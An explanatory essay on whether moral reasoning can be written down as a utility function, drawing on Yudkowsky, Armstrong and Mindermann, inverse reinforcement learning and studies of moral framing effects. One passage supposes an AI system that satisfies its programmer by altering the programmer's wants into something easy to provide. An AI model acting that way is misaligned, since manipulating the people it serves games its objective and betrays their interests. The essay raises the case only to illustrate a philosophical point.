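# Can a person's moral reasoning be extracted as a utility function?

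## What would it mean to turn a person's moral reasoning into a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choices among goods, investments and gambles. Utility functions might also describe moral judgment. People rank acts as better or worse, and they sometimes change their minds when they hear arguments about those acts. If the way a person weighs moral arguments is a procedure, somebody could in principle write it as a program that takes in arguments or cases and returns utilities.

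A person's evaluation procedure is whatever process in them turns moral arguments and cases into judgments. Extraction means writing down this procedure, or the utilities it yields, using the person's answers, their behaviour or a model of their mind. Whether extraction is possible depends on what kind of thing the procedure is and on what we want to write down.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, proposed an account of this kind in a July 2008 essay called *The Meaning of Right*. He asks how a brain comes to label acts as right before asking which acts are right. He starts with a simple planning machine that saves children's lives. The machine searches forward from the actions open to it and backward from situations in which the child lives, and it carries out the sequence of actions where the two searches meet. For this machine, the label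 "should" would stand only for the property of leading to the child's survival. Yudkowsky argues that for a human being, "should" and "right" stand for a far larger computation, which checks whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things.

The computation covers more than what the person values today. Yudkowsky doubts that he has settled terminal values (things valued for their own sake), since he is not a consistent maximizer of expected utility. He therefore includes the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them. His present values then approximate the values he would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". The computation also includes what counts as an argument, so a person has no outside standard for sorting good arguments from bad ones.

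The account is built this way mainly to allow for moral error. People once gave the lives of slaves no value, and later generations, after arguing about the general principles, came to regard this as a mistake. If "right" named only the values a person holds at the moment, the slaveholder could not have been mistaken. Yudkowsky returned to this point in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), answering a critic who took it as beyond dispute that the morality of someone called Bob prohibits abortion. He replies that Bob has no direct access to the output of his own morality. On this view, Bob's verdict is like a half-finished long division, which has a correct answer that Bob may not have reached.

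This claim is about what moral words refer to, and it doesn't explain how to extract the computation. Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that people can't write down their own computation because it is too large and they don't know what it is. Even with a full printout, nobody would have the computing power to search through every argument that might persuade them.

The account also requires a person's evaluation procedure to be well-defined, meaning that it gives exactly one output for each input, however the input is presented. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically tags every group of objects with the remainder after division by 5, so that 17 objects look "remainder-2-ish". The tag isn't physically attached to the objects, but it is still true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3, because there is a well-defined way to compute it. The remainder is the same whether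 the 17 objects lie in a row or in a heap. The rule "add the top of the fraction to the bottom", however, gives 3 for 1/2 and 6 for 2/4, although these are the same number, so it is well-defined for written fractions but not for numbers. A person's evaluation procedure could turn out to be like the remainder or like the fraction rule.

### One person's function, or everyone's

Mathematicians call a function's inputs its arguments, but "input" is the safer word where moral arguments are also discussed. A function is one-place or two-place depending on whether it takes one input or two.

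Yudkowsky explains the difference in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) with the example of Fred, an artist who draws magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred assumes that because the woman is attractive, the monster would find her attractive. He has treated a function with two inputs, the admirer and the person admired, as though it had only one. It is equally valid to treat Fred's own standard as a separate, fixed function. Yudkowsky calls this function Sexiness_20934 and notes that its specification would include skin texture and clothing but not Fred. The woman might score 5 on this function and 0.01 on the monster's, and everyone, including the monster, could agree on both numbers.

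Programmers call the step from the two-place reading to the one-place reading "currying". Addition normally takes two numbers, but supplying only a 2 produces a new function that adds 2 to any number it is given. Similarly, a two-place moral function takes a person and an act, and returns a verdict on the act by that person's standards. Supplying only the person produces a one-place function that takes only acts.

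In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky holds that when a person says "right", the word refers to a one-place function, which takes only an act as input. He tests this by imagining a pill that would make him want to kill people. A two-place function, which takes both a person and an act, would return approval for a killing once he had taken the pill. The one-place function would still return condemnation, so taking the pill would not make killing right. *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes the same point by comparing two calculators. One computes 2 + 3. The other computes whatever it will display when somebody presses those keys, so any number it displays is automatically correct. An AI system built to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants would have the second calculator's defect, since it could succeed by altering the programmer to want something easy to provide, such as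 iron atoms.

However, an argument can change a person's values too. The proposal has to allow changes made by arguments and exclude changes made by pills, using a function that is supposed to stay fixed. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned Yudkowsky about this in the comments. Yudkowsky had already rejected Ord's summary, which was that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Ord then described an imaginary Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether Mary's moral question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. He described a person's moral question as an initial state that includes the specification of how it changes.

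This answer makes the target of an extraction much more definite, since one would have to write down a starting state and a rule for revising it. Somebody would also have to decide which changes count as revisions and which count as damage, and that is a further moral choice. Yudkowsky treats learning a new fact as an approved change and being given a drug as an unapproved one, and he accepts that these are themselves moral judgments.

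### What a set of preferences must be like

The program is supposed to return utilities, and not every set of preferences has utilities to return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the conditions. For a finite list of options there are two:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person regards at least one of them as no worse than the other. Ties are allowed, but "I cannot compare them" is not.
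- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

When both conditions hold, the options can be ranked from worst to best, possibly with ties, and each rank can be given a number. When either fails, no utility function represents the preferences. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left them with the option they started with and less money.

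Completeness is harder to defend in moral matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person need not be able to compare these outcomes. Most decision theorists require only that the person could fill such gaps in their preferences without violating the other conditions. This is a problem for extraction because a questionnaire that forces a choice between them will record an answer even if the person had no preference beforehand.

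The numbers so far are ordinal, which means they give only the order of the options, not the distances between them. Weighing a life against a promise requires those distances, and the standard way to measure them is with gambles. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two, and adjust the chances until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

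This method assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and added up. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what it takes for the assumption to hold. Preferences over gambles must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
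- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this ranking survives when one mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third outcome.

Each axiom raises a problem in ethics. Someone who would refuse any chance of killing an innocent person, however small, for a modest benefit violates continuity, which requires that some probability be small enough to make the gamble acceptable. (Many people would say they refuse any risk to their own life for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.) The economist Maurice Allais introduced a well-known violation of independence in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing, a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 66 per cent chance of $2,400. But when a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66 per cent chance of nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to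 the riskier one. No utility function over the money prizes fits both choices.

If all four conditions hold, the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So a 6 in one person's function can't be compared with a 6 in another's without a further assumption relating the two scales.

The four conditions concern options, labelled A, B and C, and assume that we can tell when two descriptions refer to the same option. They also take for granted extensionality, or description invariance, which requires that two descriptions of the same option receive the same utility. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words, so every framing effect violates extensionality. This requirement matters in practice because a decision problem never comes already divided into parts. *Decision Theory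 FAQ* points out that decision rules apply only relative to some formalization of the problem, usually into states, acts and outcomes, and somebody has to supply that formalization.

Extensionality can become too easy to satisfy. In discussing transitivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher John Broome's view that the desirability of a fully specified option should not vary with the alternatives on offer. On his view, if the context affects how the person perceives the option, the description should include that fact. This is reasonable for some contexts, since leaving a party early may be a different act if the host is watching. But if every change of wording counted as a change in the option, no framing effect could occur and extensionality would exclude nothing. Giving the requirement content means deciding which differences between descriptions do not count,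 which is partly a moral task.

### What exactly would be extracted?

"Extraction" can refer to quite different products. The most modest is a function that takes a description of a case and assigns a utility to each option. This records what the person values at one time. For Mary, it would score options by her own pleasure and leave out her openness to persuasion.

A more ambitious goal might be to map each argument to the change in utility it causes. For example, given the argument that promises matter only because people get hurt when others break them, the map would return how much the utility of keeping a promise falls. One could then measure each argument separately and add up the results. This assumes that an argument has the same effect whatever the person has heard before.

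Yudkowsky's proposal needs a map that takes a sequence of arguments, in the order the person hears them, and returns a whole utility function covering everything the person would value afterward. Anything less would be insufficient if the person's present values only approximate the values they would hold after hearing all the arguments.

All of these maps are functions. A function pairs inputs with outputs, while a program is a set of instructions for getting from one to the other. Many programs can compute the same function. For example, adding two numbers and doubling the result gives the same answer as doubling each number and then adding. If Yudkowsky is right, a person has a program in their head, and an observer sees only a small part of the function it computes. A table of the person's verdicts on a thousand cases reproduces that part perfectly but doesn't include the next case, whereas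 running the program would produce a verdict on it. A function can also exist even if nobody is able to run a program that computes it, and the values a person would hold after hearing every possible argument may be such a function.

### A toy program

A small program illustrates these distinctions. It stores two weights, which start at 4 for lives and 6 for promises. To find the utility of an option, it multiplies the option's life units and promise units by their weights and adds the results. A life unit might be a small reduction in someone's risk of dying, and a promise unit might be one ordinary promise kept.

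Two arguments can change its weights. Argument A, that promises matter only through their effects on people's lives, sets the promise weight to half the life weight. Argument B, that people underrate the lives of strangers, adds 2 to the life weight. The table shows the result of each possible history and the choice between one life unit and 2.5 promise units.

| Arguments heard | Life weight, promise weight | One life unit against 2.5 promise units | Choice |
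|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6 | 4 against 15 | Promises |
| A | 4, 2 | 4 against 5 | Promises |
| B | 6, 6 | 6 against 15 | Promises |
| A, then B | 6, 2 | 6 against 5 | Life |
| B, then A | 6, 3 | 6 against 7.5 | Promises |

The last two rows contain the same two arguments in a different order and give opposite verdicts. Someone who hears A first halves the life weight while it is small, and B then increases it without changing the promise weight. Someone who hears B first increases the life weight before halving it, so A halves a larger number. This is path dependence, meaning that a person's final values depend on the sequence of experiences and arguments that led to them.

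The program is well-defined on sequences of arguments but not on sets, because each sequence gives exactly one pair of weights, while the set containing A and B gives two, one for each order. The phrase "after hearing all the arguments" describes a set, so it doesn't determine which pair results. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky allowed that hearing arguments in different orders might send people into "distinct attractors", or different stable end points.

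One life unit is worth 3 promise units after A and then B, but only 2 after B and then A. The order therefore changes the program's choice only when the alternative to one life unit is between 2 and 3 promise units. An experimenter who tested the program with one promise unit, or with four, would not detect the path dependence.

Mapping each argument to a change in utility also works badly. Argument A takes 4 off the promise weight if it comes first but only 3 if it comes after B, so A has no single effect. The effect of arguments on choices also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling both starting weights, to 8 and 12, changes no choice that the program makes before it receives any arguments. But if A and then B follow, the weights become 10 and 4, and the choice in the table becomes a tie. "Add 2" makes sense only on a fixed scale, and a person's preferences at a single moment do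 not fix one. The program contains information that is missing from every utility function it returns.

One could repair the program so that each set of arguments has a single output. Applying the arguments in alphabetical order would achieve this, but the verdict on 2.5 promises would then depend on how the arguments are labelled. One could also treat A as a standing rule that the program applies again after every later argument, so that both histories end at 6 and 3. This second repair is more appealing, but it is a different program, and a given person may not reason that way.

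### How an extraction can fail

An extraction can fail because there is no unique output to extract. This happens with the toy program, taken as a function on sets, even though we can read all of its code and the wording of the arguments makes no difference, so better data would not help. Whether actual people resemble the program, and whether a defender of the proposal could accept several end points, are questions for the later debate about idealization, the practice of replacing a person's present judgments with those they would make under better conditions.

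It can also fail because nobody can identify the program. Suppose a second program starts from the same weights and treats B in the same way, but its response to argument A is to subtract 4 from the promise weight. An observer who presents A and then B will see weights of 4 and 2, followed by 6 and 2, from both programs. They differ only if B comes first, when the original ends at 6 and 3 and the second, which is not path dependent, ends at 6 and 2. A person can hear two arguments for the first time in only one order, so the observer may never learn which program they have been studying, or even whether it gives the same output for a set of arguments whatever their order.

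Finally, the output can change with how the options are presented. Suppose the toy program finds promises by searching a description for the word "promise". It gives the full promise weight to "she keeps her promise" and none to "she keeps her word", so rewording can reverse its choice between the same two acts. A utility function needs one output for each option, but the program gives one for each string of words. Changing the order in which a person meets a set of cases, or adding an irrelevant detail, could have a similar effect on their judgments. A change in judgment caused by the order in which a person meets cases or arguments is called an order effect, and it can be a sign of two different faults. If the person met new arguments along the way, it may be path dependence in their values; if they met only the same cases in a different order, it is a fault of presentation. A list of synonyms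 would fix the toy program's problem with wording, but the observer would still be unable to tell halving from subtraction.

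## Can a person's values be identified from what they say and do?

The observer who couldn't tell halving from subtraction lacked data, and rewinding the person to try the other order would have shown which it was. Another ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation. Behaviour depends on both a person's values and how they act on them, so different values can produce the same behaviour if the person also acts on them differently.

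Suppose a beginner at chess loses their queen on the fifth move. They may be trying to win and playing badly, or they may be losing on purpose, as parents sometimes do against small children. We assume most beginners are trying to win because we already have beliefs about what people want from chess and how well beginners play. A person's moral judgments likewise depend on both what they value and how well they reason, but people agree much less about what counts as a mistake in moral reasoning than about what counts as a mistake in chess.

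### When the person makes no mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. It describes their wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The utility of a course of action is the total reward the person expects from it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this field with its counterpart in economics. Both fields usually assume that people maximize expected reward, but even then, several reward functions can explain the same choices.

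Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of zero and unit. A less obvious ambiguity is that expert behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each situation (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). For example, someone might receive a bonus on entering a situation and return it on leaving, with an adjustment for how much they discount the future. Their total changes by the same amount whatever they do, so their choices stay the same. An observer can remove some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments, but not if the person makes mistakes of an unknown kind.

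### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner p and reward function R are compatible with the person's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so the difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

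Compatibility excludes no reward function at all. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns π anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs, all of which fit any policy:

- A rational planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. On this account the person never makes a mistake.
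- An anti-rational planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is the negative of the first one. This person always does the opposite of what they want.
- An indifferent planner outputs the person's behaviour whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.

The second pair is an example of a general problem. If a sensible account (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does an account with reward −R and a planner that chooses the same actions given −R as p chooses given R, so the same behaviour is consistent with opposite values.

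### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the person's policy has 1,000 lines. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces that policy and takes only about one line of code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The indifferent planner with zero reward needs the policy program and a line that returns zero. The other two degenerate pairs need the policy program and a few lines that compare each possible action with the policy's action and pick the highest or lowest score. All three might be about 1,010 lines long.

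A sensible pair has to produce the same policy and also record the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible pair has to specify its size in each case, and do the same for every other bias. If these details bring the sensible pair to 1,300 lines, a preference for short programs will select one of the degenerate pairs.

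Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They need this condition because a language could be designed to express the sensible pair in a single character. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, because a proof would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the problem. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair and its negative have almost the same length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

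Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure also counts the time a program takes to run, the indifferent planner is still about as complex as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow others, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the rational one in the rest.

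### One pair of answers and five explanations

The degenerate pairs are easy to dismiss because nobody believes them. The problem is more serious when several believable pairs fit, as they do when wording affects a moral judgment. Suppose we describe the same act to someone in two ways:

- Nina stayed with an injured stranger, so she didn't drive her friend to the airport as she had promised.
- Nina broke her promise to drive her friend to the airport, because she stayed with an injured stranger.

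The person approves of what Nina did under the first wording and condemns it under the second. In the table, utility is positive if Nina's act is better than driving her friend and negative if it is worse.

| Explanation | Utility, first wording | Utility, second wording | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing values | +1 | −1 | Approves of acts with positive utility |
| Overreaction | +1 | +1 | Condemns too readily on reading "broke her promise" |
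| Inattention | −1 | −1 | Overlooks a promise mentioned at the end of a sentence |
| Reversal | −1 | +1 | Approves of acts with negative utility |
| No values | 0 | 0 | Gives these two answers whatever the utilities are |

All five explanations predict the same answers. A third wording would produce one more verdict, but each explanation could fit it with another entry in the reward function or another quirk in the planner.

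Requiring extensionality rules out changing values and reversal, because both give the same act two utilities. But we added that requirement because we think a mere change of wording shouldn't matter, not because of anything in the person's answers. It also leaves both overreaction and inattention possible. Either would mean that the person made a mistake, but they imply different answers about whether Nina acted well.

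Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix. A person normally behaves one way but behaves differently after somebody manipulates them with advertising, drugs or brain surgery. Two accounts fit this behaviour. In the first, the person is rational throughout and has a reward function that takes different values in the manipulated situations. In the second, the reward function stays the same and the planner stops following it once the manipulation begins. Both accounts also fit Yudkowsky's pill, and his claim that killing would still be wrong assumes the second.

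### A complete table of responses

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, considers it a wide-open problem how to work out what a person wants, even if we knew everything the person would do. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation, in any form, to what the person wants.

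The table would list what the person says after hearing arguments A and B in either order, so it would reveal any path dependence. It would also contain their answers to every follow-up question, including "Were you wrong to condemn Nina?" But these answers are also behaviour, and we'd still need to know which of them express the person's values and which are mistakes.

Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help here. A perfectly accurate model would predict that the person approves of Nina under one wording and condemns her under the other. To do better than imitation, we need a model of the person's errors that specifies which parts of their behaviour to discard. He calls this "the main affair". Researchers usually assume a simple error model, such as that people choose randomly but favour better actions. But real decisions come from many interacting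 processes shaped by evolution, and if we asked what the brain is optimizing, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by a person's values.

Christiano thinks values can be inferred from behaviour in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. Rawat and Rust describe a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The error model is easy to choose in this case because most people agree about what a wrong turn is. Christiano doubts that the method would work for designing a city or setting good policies, and moral arguments are probably closer to these tasks than to driving.

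### Whether there are values to find

Armstrong and Mindermann write as though a sensible pair exists and the difficulty is picking it out. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, questions this in a series of essays that includes *Introduction to Reducing Goodhart* (2021). He argues that a human being is a collection of atoms, and that "values" are part of a simplified model we use to predict and explain what it does, not a true set inside the person that better instruments could find. Inferring someone's values therefore relies on theory. Somebody has to decide which atoms count as the person, and what to do if the person says different things at different times.

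This changes what counts as a failed extraction. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimize for it, and writers on AI often use it to describe proxies that drift from what people truly value. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner reinterprets these arguments as showing how sets of inferred values diverge from one another. On this view, overreaction and inattention would be two models of Nina's judge that disagree, and there need not be any further fact that makes one of them correct.

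The identification results alone don't establish that people lack definite values, since a person might have values that no amount of behaviour could reveal. Steiner's better argument is that we use the idea of values because it is useful, and it is more useful in some cases than in others. He calls a preference "competent" if treating the person as having it helps to predict their behaviour across many contexts. Attributing a preference to someone helps very little with prediction if their answer changes with the phrasing of the question or the order in which they read the arguments. On this view, most people competently prefer that strangers not bleed to death, while the judgment about Nina may not be competent enough to include in an extracted utility function. But a preference that is little use for prediction may still be important, since a person may care deeply about a value they apply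 erratically.

### What people agree to call a mistake

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to people as much as to machines, so people must rely on shared assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong later proposed a method for building a utility function on such assumptions.

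Even modest assumptions rule out many combinations of planner and reward. If people usually do what promotes their aims, we can discard the anti-rational planner and the negative of every sensible pair. If they care about something, we can discard the flat reward. An assumption about how people plan can also let us distinguish failures from intended outcomes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from unsuccessful actions. They model a person as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, so a dead end can be evidence of limited foresight rather than of a wish to reach it.

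This approach assumes that the shared judgments are correct and extend to the disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite reasons to doubt this. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In Nina's case, one observer may think that "broke her promise" provokes emotion and distorts judgment, while another may think it draws attention to a fact that the first wording obscures. Both accept that wording shouldn't matter, but they choose opposite corrections.

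### Asking the person

We could instead let the person decide what counts as an error. If we showed them both wordings side by side, they might reply, "I was too hard on her." That would be evidence that they had overreacted by their own standards, not just ours. Yudkowsky's account includes the person's own sense of what counts as a good argument, which gives this approach some support.

The gain depends on trusting the later answer more than the earlier ones. The later answer corrects a mistake if the overreaction explanation is true, but is itself mistaken if the inattention explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that even the order of questions can change how they assess their own values. A person's reports of error are therefore also outputs of a planner, which may have faults.

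Somebody who accepts that considered judgments deserve more weight can still learn a great deal from the reports. That premise is reasonable, but it would have to specify what makes a judgment considered, which can't be determined from the table of responses.

### Looking inside

Reading the program in a person's head could provide evidence that a questionnaire can't, since different programs can give the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who has a strong hand and must call or fold against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win. In this hand, the two aims have exactly opposite rewards.

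Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls. Her algorithm could be one that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. It could also be one that estimates the chance from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both produce the same action here, but anyone who could read the code would see that the first is for winning money and the second is for losing it.

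This reading relies on the labels in the code. It works only if a variable named "chance of winning" does represent the chance of winning, and brains have no labelled variables. Philosophers use the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting internal symbols with what they stand for.

Even with correct labels, we might not know which parts of the mechanism behind a moral verdict to count as the person's values. Suppose a scan showed that the phrase "broke her promise" sets off a rapid reaction that pushes the person toward condemnation. We would know that the second verdict came about differently from the first, and we could rule out some versions of the inattention explanation. But the reaction might be a bias that interferes with the person's values, or it might be how they register the importance of promises.

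### Recent results on imperfect choosers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study what an observer can learn about people's values when they choose imperfectly. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses simulations to test what happens when the error model is wrong. Its simulated respondents have known weights on several priorities, but their answers depart from the rule the learning method assumes. The weights the method learns show directional biases. With real people, there are no true weights to compare against, so nobody could detect the distortion this way.

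Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. An unbiased person sees each outcome correctly, while a person with a static bias misperceives wins and losses at fixed rates. If a biased person recognizes every win but sees half of their losses as wins, a machine that pays 40 per cent of the time seems to pay 70 per cent of the time, and one that pays 60 per cent seems to pay 80.

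An unbiased person facing machines that really pay 70 and 80 per cent would choose in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two people produce identical patterns of choice over any length of time if they start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing. In simulations of up to 800 choices, statistical classifiers told the two apart with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. A simulated observer who could see the actual payouts learned the difference. It is hard to think of an equivalent in ethics, where the observer would need to know independently whether Nina's act was good.

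The same paper reports a more encouraging result for confirmation bias, in which people become more likely to see a failure as a success the more confident they are. If the observer forces a machine to fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives up on it and a biased one keeps playing. In simulations, this test reliably separated the two types after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 when the person chose freely. The test can fail for a static bias, and nobody knows whether confirmation bias can be detected by observation alone. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 forced failures would be too disruptive for real users, and that their simulations don't show that people behave this way.

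The slot-machine test works because the observer knows that the machine has failed. An interviewer could try something similar with moral views by presenting repeated counterarguments and watching whether the person changes their mind, but someone who doesn't may be biased or may have heard only bad counterarguments.

The problem of opposite values also arises in working systems. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function from several judges' comparisons, where each judge has a trust score that can be negative. The probability that a judge prefers one option to another depends on the trust score multiplied by the difference in reward. A difference of 2 with a trust score of 1 therefore predicts the same answers as a difference of −2 with a trust score of −1. Once the scale of the trust scores is fixed, the data determine the rewards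 except for an added constant and their overall sign.

Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that reliable judges outnumber those who systematically answer backward. In synthetic tests that started from a neutral reward function, their method found the correct sign in every run with three reliable judges and one backward one, but in no run with one reliable judge and three backward ones. When studying a single person, we don't have a group of judges to compare. We could treat each wording of a question as a separate judge and go with the majority, but the result would depend on who wrote the wordings and how many of each kind they included.

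In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the evidence, rather than trying to recover a single one, and choose whatever performs best under the least favourable of them. If we had narrowed Nina's case to overreaction and inattention, a cautious adviser could look for an act that is tolerable under both, such as staying with the stranger and ordering the friend a taxi.

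The caution works only if other assumptions have already narrowed the set of candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the shortfall between what an action achieves and the best that was possible. If every reward function remains a candidate, then whatever the adviser does, the regret under at least one of them is at least half of the worst possible. If the set still includes the negative of the person's values, the taxi may be the worst choice available.

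## Do people judge the same act differently when it is worded differently?

Like the imaginary person who judged Nina, real people sometimes approve of an act under one wording and condemn it under another. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s, but they disagree about how common it is. A single utility function could still approximate a person's judgments well if rewording changes one verdict in a hundred, but if it changes one in three, the function will depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

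### The disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. Participants chose between two public health programmes, but two groups read different descriptions:

- The first group chose between A, which would save 200 people, and B, which had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.
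- The second group chose between C, under which 400 people would die, and D, which had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would.

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72 per cent of the first group favoured A, while 22 per cent of the second group favoured C. Most people took the safe option when they read about saving lives, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because one description is positive and the other is negative. Like every framing effect, it violates extensionality, so no utility function over outcomes fits both majorities' choices.

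Many researchers have repeated the experiment. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gathers 116 measurements of the effect that used the original problem unchanged. It reports the effect's size as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The average d was 0.55, so the effect is real but less than half as large as in Tversky and Kahneman's original result, whose percentages convert to a d of about 1.2.

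Framing effects have held up better than priming effects, in which something incidental, such as holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk, supposedly shifts people's judgments. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, priming effects are not real and we should stop treating framing as part of the same phenomenon.

### Saving five or killing one

The disease problem involves a gamble, so the wording might change people's attitude to risk rather than their moral views. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill removed the gamble in 1996 by using trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is heading toward five workmen, and somebody can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. They knew in both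 cases that five people would live and one would die.

This result may be less dependable than the one from the disease problem. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a later study with 1,040 participants, was designed to correct the methodological faults of earlier work. It also tested framing in the trolley dilemma and found no significant difference in participants' choices between wordings.

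Researchers also vary the word they use to ask for a verdict. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave people 15 short cases and asked whether the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Psychologists often treat such terms as synonyms, but *It's not right but it's permitted* reports mixed evidence on whether they are interchangeable. Different answers could sometimes reflect a difference in meaning rather than a framing effect, since a person can do something forbidden without being blameworthy. But anyone fitting a utility function to moral verdicts would have to choose one of these words, and the choice could change the function.

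### How large is the average effect?

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral scenario in both positive and negative terms, either to different groups or to the same people at different times, and the expected outcome had to be the same under both descriptions. In the studies that compared groups, the average effect size (d) was 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57.

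If half of people approved of an act under the less favourable wording, a d of 0.50 would mean that about 69 per cent approved under the more favourable one.

The true figure is probably lower. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, and McDonald and colleagues found signs of this. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and suspiciously many results fell close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. To correct for this, they used trim and fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the small studies are spread evenly around the average. Adding 93 studies reduced d to 0.22, enough to raise approval from 50 per cent to about 59. The correction is a guess, because it assumes that unpublished studies caused the uneven pattern.

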